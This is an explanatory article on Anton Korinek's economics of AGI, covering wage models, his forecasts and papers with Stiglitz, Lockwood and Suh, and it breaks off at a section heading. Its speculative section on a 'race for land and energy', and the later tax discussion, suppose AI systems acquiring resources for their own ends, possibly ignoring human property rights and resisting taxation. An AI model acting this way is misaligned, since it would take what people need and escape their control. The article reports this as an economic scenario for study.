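# Anton Korinek's economics of artificial general intelligence

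## Korinek's case to economists and his role at the NBER

Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who studies what happens to output, wages and incomes if machines come to do all the work people do. He holds posts in the university's economics department and its Darden School of Business. He and two colleagues organize research on the subject for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Since 2026 he has also led work on it at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

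Korinek's earlier research dealt with the mechanics of financial crises and included an influential framework for regulating capital flows in emerging economies, according to his UVA Darden faculty profile, *Anton Korinek*. He turned to AI in 2015. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports that Korinek had long been interested in neural networks, saw AI improving rapidly, and had just become a father. Before he joined the Virginia faculty, he warned his future colleagues that his research was moving to AI.

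The NBER, founded in 1920, is a private, non-profit and non-partisan organization. Its economists share new findings with each other for comment mainly through its working papers. The NBER states that these papers have not been peer-reviewed, and it requires authors to disclose financial and other interests. Some of Korinek's best-known work on AI first appeared in this series. The bureau's name on a paper is a sign of who wrote it, but little evidence that referees have checked it.

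### Five terms

Korinek and his co-author Donghyun Suh define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to perform all tasks that humans can perform. Elsewhere, Korinek limits the term to intellectual tasks and adds capable robots as a separate assumption. Transformative AI is a looser term for AI whose economic effects would be comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution, whether or not it can do everything a human can.

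The marginal product of labor is the extra output from one more worker. If a bakery makes 900 loaves a day with nine workers and 960 with ten, the tenth adds 60 loaves. In a competitive market, pay depends on those 60 loaves, not on the average of 96 per worker. The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers. It can fall while total pay rises. If income doubles from 100 to 200 and the labor share drops from 60 to 40 percent, workers together receive 80, up from 60.

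The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. When it is below one, a shortage of one input limits what the other can produce, as when a haulage firm buys trucks but cannot find drivers. When it is infinite, the inputs are interchangeable and firms buy the cheaper one. Much of the argument about AGI concerns how large this elasticity is between human work and machines.

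### The workshop, the book and the research agenda

Korinek's work at the NBER concerns transformative AI. According to the NBER, he, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford ran a workshop at Stanford on September 18 and 19, 2025, with funding from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft. The bureau also holds an older annual conference on AI in general, and NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* lists other organizers for it.

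Brynjolfsson opened it by asking the authors to "suspend disbelief", assume that transformative AI exists, and work out what follows for their own field. He described such AI as a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek explain this as millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest human minds, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. The papers' conclusions are therefore conditional on such AI existing, and cannot serve as evidence that it is coming.

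The University of Chicago Press published sixteen studies from the workshop as *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. The contributors do not all reach the same conclusions. Pascual Restrepo finds that in the long run the labor share tends toward zero even if people keep some economic role. Ben Jones finds that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption limit the speed of innovation even when intelligence is unlimited.

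The three organizers also wrote *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), which names nine "Grand Challenges" for further work. Three are familiar topics in economics (growth, innovation and income distribution), and six go further: decision-making power, economic rivalry between states, the flow of information, the dangers of AI, people's well-being, and the transition from the present economy to the next. Chapters in the book treat some of these challenges in concrete terms.

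Decision-making power is perhaps the least obvious of them. Friedrich Hayek argued that markets beat central planning because knowledge of local conditions is scattered among millions of people and no planner can collect it. Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in their chapter that AI could extract and process such knowledge at scale. Central direction might then become more efficient than markets, and control over the AI systems would become the main question of political economy. Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet model a problem with information flows. If AI passes on every new piece of information perfectly, whoever paid to discover it is less likely to recover the cost. People then produce less original information, and AI has less to pass on. On the transition, Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre find that many of the American workers most exposed to AI are also well placed to adapt, but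 7.2 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are highly exposed and have little capacity to adjust.

The organizers thought their profession was unprepared for AI. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a passage from the agenda that describes institutions, skills and economic models as "struggling to keep pace" with the technology. Part of the problem is that existing work is out of date. The NBER's previous volume on AI, from 2019, dealt with systems that did one task well. Official statistics are even older. Diane Coyle and John Poquiz show in the new book that GDP, which was designed for an industrial economy, misses free digital goods and improvements in personalized services. Korinek thinks the most serious gap is in economic models, which treat human labor as the input that is always scarce.

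### The argument for taking AGI seriously

Korinek's argument starts from the brain. In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, an essay for the magazine of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Korinek (2023) ranks all work tasks by complexity and describes two views of the ranking. On the first, complexity has no upper limit, so people can keep moving to harder tasks as machines take over the simpler ones, as has seemed to be the case since the Industrial Revolution. The second view treats the brain as a computing device that turns sensory signals into thoughts, feelings and actions. Biology limits its capacity, so there is a most complex task that people can do, and once a machine surpasses that level, people have no harder tasks to move to. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had described the brain in much the same way at the first NBER conference on AI in 2017, saying it is "made of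 meat, but it's a computer".

A finite brain means there is a level for machines to reach, but it doesn't establish when they will reach it or how much that will cost. In the essay, Korinek treats both views as real possibilities and plans for each.

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, notes that the computing power used to train leading AI systems had doubled every six months. Chips became twice as efficient only every two years. Over two years, then, computing power grew 16-fold and more efficient chips account for a factor of two, which leaves an eightfold rise in spending, or nearly a tripling each year. Better algorithms made each unit of computing power go about 2.5 times further each year. Combined with the fourfold annual growth in computing power, this made "effective" computing power grow tenfold a year.

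A tenfold increase in inputs does not make an AI system ten times as capable. Scaling laws describe how much better AI systems get at prediction as they grow and train on more data. Korinek relies on these laws, and on a mathematical result that neural networks can in principle approximate any function, to argue that machines could come to do everything the brain does. Neither establishes what share of paid work a model of a given size can take over. By Korinek's reckoning, the spending trend would also lead to trillion-dollar training runs by the end of the decade, and spending at that scale cannot keep tripling every year for very long.

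He then presents the economics as three production functions. In each, *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, and *F* is the rule for combining inputs.

- Before the Industrial Revolution, *Y* = *A F*(*T*, *L*), with land *T* and labor *L*. Land was fixed and people multiplied until an extra worker produced just enough to survive on.
- In the industrial age, *Y* = *A F*(*K*, *L*). Factories and machines, the capital *K*, could multiply, while the number of workers grew slowly. Labor became the bottleneck, and its average return rose about 20-fold.
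- With AGI and capable robots, *Y* = *A F*(*K*, *L* + *M*), where *M* counts machines that do what workers do.

The plus sign is the only new element. It makes a worker and a machine perfect substitutes, so they earn the same in a competitive market.

An invented example shows the consequence. Let *F* be the square root of capital times labor, and let *A* = 1. With 400 units of capital and 100 workers, output is 200. Under this rule labor and capital each receive half, so a worker earns 1 and a unit of capital earns 0.25. Suppose investors can build worker-like machines for the price of a unit of ordinary capital. A machine at first earns four times as much as a unit of capital, so they build machines until the two returns are equal, at 300 machines. Output doubles to 400, but the 100 workers and 300 machines share half of it, or 200. The wage therefore halves to 0.5, and the human workers'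 share of income falls from 50 to 12.5 percent.

From that point the wage stops falling. It stays at 0.5 if ordinary capital and machines keep growing at the same rate, and better technology raises it. Korinek writes that wages will diminish as machines accumulate. In the simple equation, this holds while labor goes from scarce to abundant. For wages to keep falling after that, production would need another input in fixed supply, such as land. He expects land, energy and raw materials to become more expensive relative to labor, which would hurt people who live on wages and pay rent. The example also shows why he thinks society can afford to compensate workers, since they lose 50 in total while output rises by 200.

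Finally, Korinek argues that because nobody knows whether or when AGI will arrive, governments should prepare for several possible futures, just as economists advise investors to diversify. He wants governments to test taxes, safety nets and monetary policy against scenarios ranging from business as usual to AGI within a few years, and to watch benchmarks, investment, adoption and labor markets to see which scenario is unfolding.

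### One more wave of automation?

Many economists expect AI to have far more ordinary effects. Machines have been displacing workers for two centuries, while new jobs have appeared and wages have risen. The best-known such estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, who adds up the tasks AI can plausibly take over and the costs it would save on each. He finds that AI would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual productivity growth over a decade. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) contrasts such modest near-term estimates with models like Korinek's, in which extensive automation changes the growth rate and the labor share altogether.

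Korinek includes the modest outcome as the first of his scenarios, but he disputes the inference from history. Displaced workers found new work because there were harder tasks that only people could do, and those tasks can run out if the brain's range is finite. A more technical form of the objection appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Korinek accepts the principle but denies that it protects wages, because it guarantees some gain from trade but doesn't determine how the terms of trade develop. Horses still have a comparative advantage over engines in some tasks, but the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value.

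Acemoglu's figure concerns what AI can profitably do within ten years, while Korinek's equation concerns AI that can do everything, so neither refutes the other. Korinek's case is more open to challenge on what work people will still want humans to do. In the 2023 essay he allowed that "nostalgic" jobs, such as those of priests and judges, could sustain demand for human labor forever. A year later he listed eight sources of such demand, including legal requirements, trust, religion and the wish to watch human athletes, and judged that many would prove temporary. That judgment is a guess about tastes and laws that can't be settled from the production function.

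Acemoglu's view has shifted somewhat. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that recent advances made him more worried about near-term disruption. In July 2026 he joined more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, in signing a statement that Korinek helped to organize. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's release, *We Must Act Now* (2026), warns of a transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. Acemoglu still does not share Korinek's view of AGI, though. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, which Gans (2026) collected that October, he called current models impressive but suggested that the laboratories may be creating "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence".

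### What he has said about timing

Korinek often quotes other people's forecasts next to his own, so readers can easily mistake their dates for his. His main outside source is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who laid the foundations of deep learning. The record also includes slides from October 2024, JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), and a lecture at the San Francisco Fed, Korinek (2025), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*.

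| Date and source | Korinek's own estimate | Forecasts he reports |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, Korinek | No AGI soon, AGI in 20 years, AGI in five years: more than 10 percent each | Hinton: AGI in 5 to 20 years |
| September 2024, Korinek | No probability for AGI, which he assumes for clarity; robots able to do any human task will likely take more than five years | Hinton again; Sam Altman of OpenAI: about five years |
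| October 2024, JVI | The same three scenarios, each above 10 percent, with the fast one now at three to five years | None beside the scenarios |
| April 2025, Korinek | Noticeable effects of AI agents on productivity and jobs within 12 months, held with little confidence | The leading laboratories: closest to his fast scenario, now two to five years |
| September 2026, Cole | AI "will completely change our world" in the coming few years | None |

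Korinek's probabilities commit him to rather little. If each of three scenarios has more than a 10 percent chance, the two with AGI together have more than a 20 percent chance, and no single scenario can reach 80 percent. The dates in the 2023 essay match the two ends of Hinton's range, and the 2024 paper makes the link explicit. The number of years until the fast scenario keeps shrinking, but its calendar date has not moved earlier. Five years from December 2023 is the end of 2028, and two to five years from April 2025 is 2027 to 2030.

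Korinek's 2025 forecast is the only one tested so far. He expected a productivity gain from AI agents to show up in macroeconomic statistics within a year. Seventeen months later, Cole quotes him as saying that from a macro perspective "you can't really see AI anywhere yet". He explains that companies are still learning how to use the tools and that output in cognitive work is hard to measure. At the Fed, he had said that AI had made him more productive, but that statisticians value such work largely by salaries, and his had not changed. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes his claim harder to check, because the statistics would look weak whether the gains were small or were large but unmeasured. He points to investment in AI, which had grown 2.5-fold a year for two years, as a sign of what is coming, though this is evidence of what investors expect.

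In the same interview he says that full automation of AI research could bring a growth explosion as little as three years later. He gives no date for the automation.

### The move to Anthropic

Korinek's connection with Anthropic began in 2025, when he joined its Economic Advisory Council. Hendrick (2025), in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*, notes that he took no pay for the role, to keep his independence as a researcher. Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026) reported on March 16 that Anthropic had named him among the founding hires of a new research institute. He would join the Economic Research team, on leave from his professorship, to lead an effort on how transformative AI could reshape economic activity.

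The core of his argument predates his move to Anthropic. He published the scenarios in 2023 and the three production functions in 2024, and anyone can redo the algebra. The inputs to his later work need more scrutiny, especially those about how fast AI capabilities will grow. In the announcement that named him, Anthropic predicted "far more dramatic progress" within two years, and the company earns more if businesses and investors believe it. Anthropic also has data on its own models that outside economists lack, which could improve his estimates. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the first large product of the move, includes a notice that the views are the authors' own and that they used Claude as a research and writing assistant. Its scenarios for 2030 range from a barely visible effect on growth to a transformed economy.

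## Who gains and who loses when machines replace workers: the papers with Joseph Stiglitz

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate at Columbia University, study worker-replacing technological progress, which creates machines that can fully replace human labor. They think economists who say that technology can make everybody better off also have to say how.

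### Compensation as missing insurance

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that an ideal market would have compensated workers displaced by machines. Supporters of such payments usually appeal to fairness, while opponents object that they interfere with the market. Suppose two people know that AI will leave one of them with an income of 150 and the other with 30, but don't know who will get which. If both dislike risk, they will agree in advance that the winner pays the loser 60, so that each ends up with 90. Nobody offered workers such a contract, so a government that compensates them is supplying the missing insurance, and in this sense it makes the economy more efficient.

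Korinek and Stiglitz give several reasons why the insurance doesn't exist. Workers, or perhaps their ancestors, would have had to buy it before anyone took AI seriously, because the premium rises as soon as the danger looks real. It is also hard to write a contract about something nobody has invented. Innovators, the natural sellers, know more about the technology than workers do, and they would have little reason to innovate if they had to hand over all their gains.

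That last reason limits the argument, because even an ideal insurer would offer only partial cover. Korinek and Stiglitz think this limit matters little for the very rich. They doubt that Bill Gates would have invested much less had he known that the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion. The argument also depends on judging efficiency from the position of people who don't yet know their place in the economy, so someone who already owns the machines can accept the economics and still reject that starting point.

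### When everyone can gain

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. When redistribution costs nothing and markets work well, any innovation that raises output can be a Pareto improvement, but it won't be one automatically. Korinek and Stiglitz say the Luddites, who opposed textile machinery in England, were rational, because workers who lose from an innovation and get no compensation have good reason to resist it. Where workers are a majority of voters, it is in innovators' own interest to share the gains.

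When redistribution wastes money, the people who gain from an innovation may not gain enough to compensate those who lose. Suppose an innovation brings innovators 20 and costs workers 10. If taxes and transfers waste a quarter of the money, the government must take 13.3 from innovators to give workers 10, and innovators still gain overall. If they waste 60 percent, the government must take 25, which is more than innovators gained, so at least one group ends up worse off.

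When markets work badly, an innovation can even hurt everyone. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of farming in the early twentieth century, when better methods pushed down crop prices and farm incomes. Farmers needed money to move to the cities, but their land had lost value and banks wouldn't lend to them. They stayed on their farms and stopped buying manufactured goods, which hurt city workers too. Korinek and Stiglitz offer this as one interpretation of the Great Depression, and economists have others.

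Korinek and Stiglitz admit that it is hard to tell which case describes a real economy. They lean toward the hopeful one because a government can change many things besides taxes, including patents, competition law and schooling, and each change gives it another way to compensate the losers. This is plausible, but it makes their optimism hard to refute, since there is always some combination of policies that nobody has tried.

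In a more recent model, from *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), AI raises the wages of workers who complement it and lowers, in absolute terms, the wages of workers it can replace. Transfers from the first group to the second can again leave both better off. But the model holds the supply of labor fixed, so it leaves out the difficulty that taxing wages can discourage work.

### What one more machine does to wages

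Korinek and Stiglitz trace rising inequality to two channels. The first is the surplus that innovators earn when patents, rare skills or a dominant market position bring them far more than they spent on innovating. Even when anyone can try to innovate, a few earn enormous sums and most earn little. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest stronger competition policy, more public research and giving workers shares in companies.

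The other channel is the change in wages and prices, which affects people who had nothing to do with the invention. The authors study it with an earlier version of the equation Korinek later used for AGI:

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*)

Human labor is now *H*, while *K* and *M* are capital and machine labor as before. The authors assume constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles output. In a competitive market, payments to labor and capital then add up exactly to output:

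(*H* + *M*) *F*<sub>L</sub> + *K F*<sub>K</sub> = *Y*

*F*<sub>L</sub> is the marginal product of labor, which is the wage, and *F*<sub>K</sub> is that of capital. Now add one small unit of machine labor. Output rises by *F*<sub>L</sub>, and the new machine earns exactly that amount. Nothing is left over, so the changes in everyone else's income must cancel out:

(*H* + *M*) *F*<sub>LL</sub> + *K F*<sub>KL</sub> = 0

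The first term is the fall in pay for existing labor, because labor has become less scarce. The second, which is equal in size, is the rise in capital's income, because each unit of capital now has more labor to work with.

In an example economy with 100 units of capital and 100 human workers, output is again the square root of capital times labor, so capital and labor each receive half. The first machine worker adds about 0.5 to output and also moves about 0.25 from human workers to the owners of capital. After 44 machine workers are added, the incomes are as follows.

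| | Before | With 44 machine workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 50 | 41.7 |
| Owners of machine workers | 0 | 18.3 |
| Owners of capital | 50 | 60 |
| Total output | 100 | 120 |

The owners of capital gain 10 without having done anything. Of this, 8.3 comes from human workers and 1.7 from the owners of the earlier machines, whose earnings fall as later ones arrive. A tax of 8.3 on the owners of capital would restore human pay to 50 and still leave those owners better off than before. The example leaves out the cost of building the machines, which would reduce the total gain but not the windfall to owners of existing capital.

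### Old capital, new capital and land

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that taxing this windfall does no economic damage, because the capital already exists and its owners can't undo the decision to build it. They add that the government must be able to tell old capital from new. This condition is hard to meet, because companies replace and upgrade equipment all the time, and an owner could sell an old factory and build another. Investors who have seen one windfall taxed may also expect the next one to be taxed.

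The caveat matters all the more because new capital restores wages. In the example, suppose investors respond to the higher return by increasing ordinary capital from 100 to 144, to match the 144 human and machine workers. Output rises to 144 and human pay returns to 50, its starting level, though the workers' share of income has dropped from 50 to about 35 percent. A tax that also fell on new capital would slow this recovery in pay.

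In the paper's simplest long-run case, capital adjusts freely and wages stay the same while the human share of income shrinks toward zero. Whether wages stay the same also depends on what a machine worker costs. In the example, they do if a machine worker costs as much to build as a unit of capital. If the cost falls to a quarter of that amount, investors build machine workers until the wage has halved. Korinek and Stiglitz also cite work finding that the capital stock may take decades to catch up.

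The outlook for workers is worse if production depends on a factor in fixed supply, such as land. Wages then keep falling as machines multiply, and the factor's owners get the gains. Even if land hardly matters for production, rich owners may push workers to the edge of the city.

Here the argument for a tax is much stronger. A landowner who pays more tax can't respond by making less land, so the government can take a large part of the rent and give it to workers without reducing output. The difficulty is taxing the land without also taxing the buildings and improvements on it. Some factors are also less fixed than land. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, count unique datasets as fixed factors, but people have to collect data, and a heavy tax could discourage them from doing so.

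When direct transfers are impossible, Korinek and Stiglitz propose combining patent law with capital taxes. Longer patents encourage innovators to create more machine labor, which lowers wages, and a tax on capital compensates workers for the loss. This works only if owners of capital don't cut their investment much in response to the tax.

### Would the winners pay?

The economist Tyler Cowen was the paper's discussant at the NBER's 2017 conference on AI, as he confirms in a short blog post, *NBER conference artificial intelligence* (Cowen 2017). His chapter in the conference volume, *Neglected Open Questions in the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Cowen 2019), doesn't name the paper, but several of its points are relevant. The first is that automation makes goods cheaper, so a worker who loses pay recovers some of the loss as a consumer. Korinek and Stiglitz's model already allows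 for this in part, since it has a single good and measures wages in units of it. Cowen's point matters more if the goods that poorer people buy fall in price fastest, and less if they spend most of their money on rent.

Cowen's doubts about politics are harder to answer. His examples of countries whose citizens hardly work today are Brunei and Qatar, where the state hands out oil money and foreigners do much of the labor. Neither is a democracy. He suspects that when nearly all of a country's income passes through the government, whoever controls the source of that income can buy off the opposition. Korinek and Stiglitz show that compensation is affordable but set the politics aside as beyond the scope of their paper, though they warn that rich innovators may use their influence to resist redistribution.

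Cowen also thinks governments may have to redistribute status, which is harder than sending money. Make-work jobs could fail to give people status if everyone can see that the work isn't needed.

### Unemployment

Like most economists, Korinek and Stiglitz reject the idea that an economy has a fixed number of jobs, but they see two ways technology can still cause unemployment.

In one case, wages don't fall far enough to keep everyone employed. Workers who think a pay cut is unfair may put in less effort, so employers keep wages up and hire fewer people. In the earlier example, if the wage stays at 0.5 and capital at 100, firms want only 100 workers, human or machine. With 44 machines running, they employ 56 people. Output is then 100, the same as before the machines arrived, but total human pay has dropped from 50 to 28. A grimmer possibility, familiar from the economics of poor countries,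 is that the market wage falls below the cost of food and shelter. People can't live on that wage and stay fit to work, so employers won't hire at it.

The other way is a slow transition, in which jobs disappear faster than people can find new ones or learn the skills for them. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of the Depression, which they say ended when the war effort moved people from farms to cities and trained them for factory work. The transition takes even longer if wages are also slow to fall.

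Korinek and Stiglitz don't settle whether people need work for its own sake. If jobs provide meaning, the government should subsidize jobs as well as hand out cash. But most people live meaningful lives after they retire, which suggests that other things can provide meaning too.

### A race for land and energy

The paper ends with a speculative section on machines more intelligent than people. In one scenario, the rich use technology to enhance their minds and leave everyone else behind. In the other, AI systems act on their own and acquire resources for themselves.

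Korinek and Stiglitz describe the second scenario with the ideas of Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until there is barely enough for people to survive on. Humans and AI systems both turn resources into output and use some of it to maintain and reproduce themselves. The machines keep getting better at producing and reproducing, while human biology hardly changes. At first people benefit, because the machines are productive and mostly need things like silicon that people don't want. Later, demand from the machines raises the price of land and energy. The human population can then shrink without anyone starving, if many couples decide they can't afford the space and education they want for their children.

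Korinek and Stiglitz's remedy is to give people permanent rights to land and energy and forbid them to sell these to machines, which would create a kind of human "reservation". In a footnote they concede that this assumes the machines will respect property rights. If they don't, the tax and transfer policies in the rest of the paper fail as well.

### Steering technological progress

If compensation is so uncertain, society could try to influence which machines get built. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) examines what makes an innovation good for workers. The innovation should complement human labor. Labor's share of the cost of producing the goods involved also matters, as does how poor the affected workers are compared with everyone else.

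*Steering Technological Progress*, an earlier draft by Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), compares navigation systems, which let people who don't know a city work as drivers, with self-driving cars, which may replace them. But the draft's mathematics shows that helping workers produce more doesn't always raise their pay. When capital and labor can't easily replace each other (an elasticity of substitution below one), making workers more productive is like adding workers who compete for the same capital.

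If the elasticity of substitution between workers and capital is one half, and each receives 50 of an output of 100, a technology that doubles what each worker can do raises output to 133 but cuts workers' income to 44. If the technology doubles the effectiveness of capital instead, output also rises to 133, but workers receive 89. Korinek and Stiglitz consider an elasticity below one the more realistic case, and they think something like the first outcome happened to drivers when ride-hailing apps made each of them more efficient. This is hard to reconcile with their use of "intelligent assistants" as a standard example of AI that is good for workers.

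Steering reduces output because it means passing over the most productive technology. In the draft's model of automation, suppose it is most efficient to automate 40 percent of tasks, which gives output of 100, of which workers receive 60. If the government holds automation to 30 percent, output falls to 97.9 and workers receive 68.5. Steering thus gives workers 8.5 more but lowers output by 2.1. If the government could instead tax and transfer the same 8.5 while wasting less than 2.1, it should do that and not steer. Steering is therefore more valuable where safety nets are weak, as the 2026 paper states.

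Korinek and Stiglitz also find that as technology devalues labor, the benefits of steering it first grow and then, past a critical threshold, decline, and the best policy shifts toward redistribution. Raising wages does less for workers as their share of income shrinks. A 10 percent raise gives them an extra $6 when they earn $60 of every $100 of income, but only 50 cents when they earn $5. Past the threshold, the two economists would steer technology more toward human well-being than toward labor productivity. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek describes steering as a way to buy time. He wants governments to use that time to start building other sources of income, such as public stakes in AI companies or a universal income that grows with non-labor income.

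Other economists would use steering more sparingly. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find in *Should Robots be Taxed?* (2017) that taxing robots is worthwhile only while today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, are still in the labor force. Once they retire, the best tax is zero, because younger people can choose their skills with automation in mind. This assumes there are occupations left to choose, which AGI would put in doubt. Daron Acemoglu agrees with Korinek and Stiglitz that markets can push technology in the wrong direction. But in *Distorted Innovation* (2023) he still considers the market best placed to experiment and innovate, and he doesn't rely on governments to judge which sectors are promising. Korinek and Stiglitz's version of steering would be difficult to carry out, because an official would have to estimate, before a technology exists, how easily it will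 replace labor and how much demand will grow when prices fall.

### Countries that lose as a whole

A government can compensate its own workers only if it can tax the people who gain. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) point out that many developing countries compete in world markets by offering cheap labor and natural resources, and AI may reduce the need for both. In their model of a resource exporter, natural resources earn a fixed share of world output. If new technology cut that share from 20 to 10 percent, world output would have to double to keep the exporter's income the same. The profits from the technology would tend to go to a few dominant firms in rich countries.

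No world government exists to tax those firms and pay the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz propose international tax rules that let countries tax digital business within their borders, a global minimum tax on capital, and development strategies that rely less on manufacturing exports and more on agriculture and services. Cowen had raised a similar worry in his chapter. If factories employ hardly anyone, companies have no reason to build them where wages are low, and Africa may never develop the way Japan and South Korea did.

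### Taxes when labor loses its value

Governments in rich countries raise most of their revenue from wages. Korinek and Lee Lockwood, a colleague at the University of Virginia, ask what governments could tax instead. Their first answer is consumption. A consumption tax also partly solves the problem of how to tax old capital without discouraging new capital. With a constant tax of 25 percent, someone with $1,000 of existing wealth can buy only $800 worth of goods, so the tax reaches old capital. Yet it doesn't penalize new saving. At 5 percent interest, $100 buys goods worth $80 today or $84 next year, so the saver still gains 5 percent. Korinek and Lockwood therefore favor taxes on AI services that people buy for their own use. They oppose taxes on robots and computing power at this stage, because these would discourage investment.

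Consumption taxes stop working if AI systems come to use most of the economy's resources for their own purposes, since human spending would then be a small part of the total. In that case, the authors would tax the machines' capital directly. They compare deciding how much to tax to harvesting, because whatever people take now can't grow into more later. In a simple version of the problem, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4 percent. At that rate, people would take 40 from AGI capital worth 1,000 in the first year and leave the rest to grow.

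Matthew Weinzierl, a Harvard economist, responded to an earlier version in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025). He finds the tax proposals less radical than they sound, since most rich countries already tax consumption and capital taxes are common too. He worries more about people without work and doubts that a universal basic income would be enough for them. He would rather use the revenue to subsidize work, including currently unpaid work that people find meaningful. He also asks why machines that run the economy for their own ends would let people tax them at all.

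## When automation raises wages and when it makes them collapse

In Korinek's papers with Stiglitz, machine workers can do everything a person does as soon as they are built. In practice, machines take over some tasks and leave the rest to people. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study how wages change as automation goes from partial to full. Suh completed a doctorate under Korinek in 2024, and Korinek's June 2025 CV still listed the study as a working paper (Korinek 2025).

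### Tasks ranked by complexity

Korinek and Suh divide work into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides, understanding a student's question and noticing when a student looks puzzled. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, which often differs from how hard people find them. Walking over uneven ground takes a machine far more computation than adding up a column of numbers.

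The automation index is the complexity of the hardest task that machines can do at a given time. Korinek and Suh assume that it grows exponentially, as computing power has. The share of tasks that machines can do is Φ (phi), so if Φ is 0.6, only people can do the other 40 percent.

Economists who study automation often point out that technology keeps creating new tasks for people. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs recombine old tasks. A prompt engineer decides what to ask an AI system, writes the request, reads the answer and judges whether to try again. People did all of these things before such systems existed. Once machines can do every small task, they can also do any job made up of them. This argument holds only if machines also learn to combine the tasks.

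Jobs may also survive after machines can do most of their tasks. In the model of *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), a job needs a person as long as it has at least one core task that machines can't do. Suppose every job has ten core tasks, drawn at random. When machines can do 90 percent of tasks, about 65 percent of jobs still need a person. At 99 percent, only about 10 percent of jobs do. Employment could therefore stay fairly high until automation is nearly complete.

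The ranking is open to dispute. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), machines take over work whose results are easy to measure, however much skill it requires. If so, growth in computing power is a poor guide to how fast Φ will rise. Korinek and Suh's wage results would still hold, because they depend on the share of tasks machines can do, not on which tasks.

### Two forces on the wage

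Production needs all of the tasks, and one is a poor substitute for another, so the elasticity of substitution σ is below one. Firms spread *K* units of capital evenly over the automated tasks and *L* workers over the rest. One unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one worker. With *A* as the level of technology, output is

*Y* = *A* [*K*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> Φ<sup>1/σ</sup> + *L*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> (1 − Φ)<sup>1/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

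This formula holds as long as labor is scarce, which requires

*K*/*L* > Φ/(1 − Φ)

For labor to stay scarce, each automated task must have more capital than each remaining task has labor. When machines can do 80 percent of tasks, the economy needs more than four units of capital per worker. With less than that, firms gain by putting some workers on automated tasks. A worker and a unit of capital are then interchangeable, so wages collapse to *A*, which is also what a unit of capital earns, and output is *A*(*K* + *L*). The elasticity doesn't appear in the condition, so labor stops being scarce at the same point however much the tasks depend on one another.

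For example, when *K* = *L* = *A* = 1 and the elasticity is 0.5, output is 1/(Φ² + (1 − Φ)²), and the wage is output squared times (1 − Φ)².

| Automated share Φ | Output | Wage | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.60 | 1.44 | 0.16 |
| 0.29 | 1.70 | 1.46 | 0.24 |
| 0.40 | 1.92 | 1.33 | 0.59 |
| 0.50 and above | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The wage peaks near Φ = 0.29 and returns to its starting level at Φ = 0.5, although output has doubled by then. The productivity effect raises the wage because the economy produces more when abundant capital takes over tasks from scarce workers. The displacement effect lowers it because the same workers crowd into fewer tasks. Between Φ = 0 and Φ = 0.25, productivity multiplies the wage by 2.56 and displacement multiplies it by 0.56, so the wage rises by 44 percent. Between Φ = 0.25 and Φ = 0.5, the factors are 1.56 and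 0.44, and the wage falls by 31 percent.

Wages can fall more steeply after a longer rise. With ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of 0.2, the wage rises almost sevenfold until machines can do a little over 80 percent of tasks, then falls about 85 percent before machines can do 91 percent. Rising wages during automation are therefore weak evidence that wages will keep rising. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, urges governments in *Getting Korea's Narrative Right* (2025) to see AGI as a productivity shock and not as a force that eliminates work. In Korinek and Suh's model, the same automation raises productivity and eliminates work, and the amount of capital determines which effect is stronger.

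### The race between automation and capital

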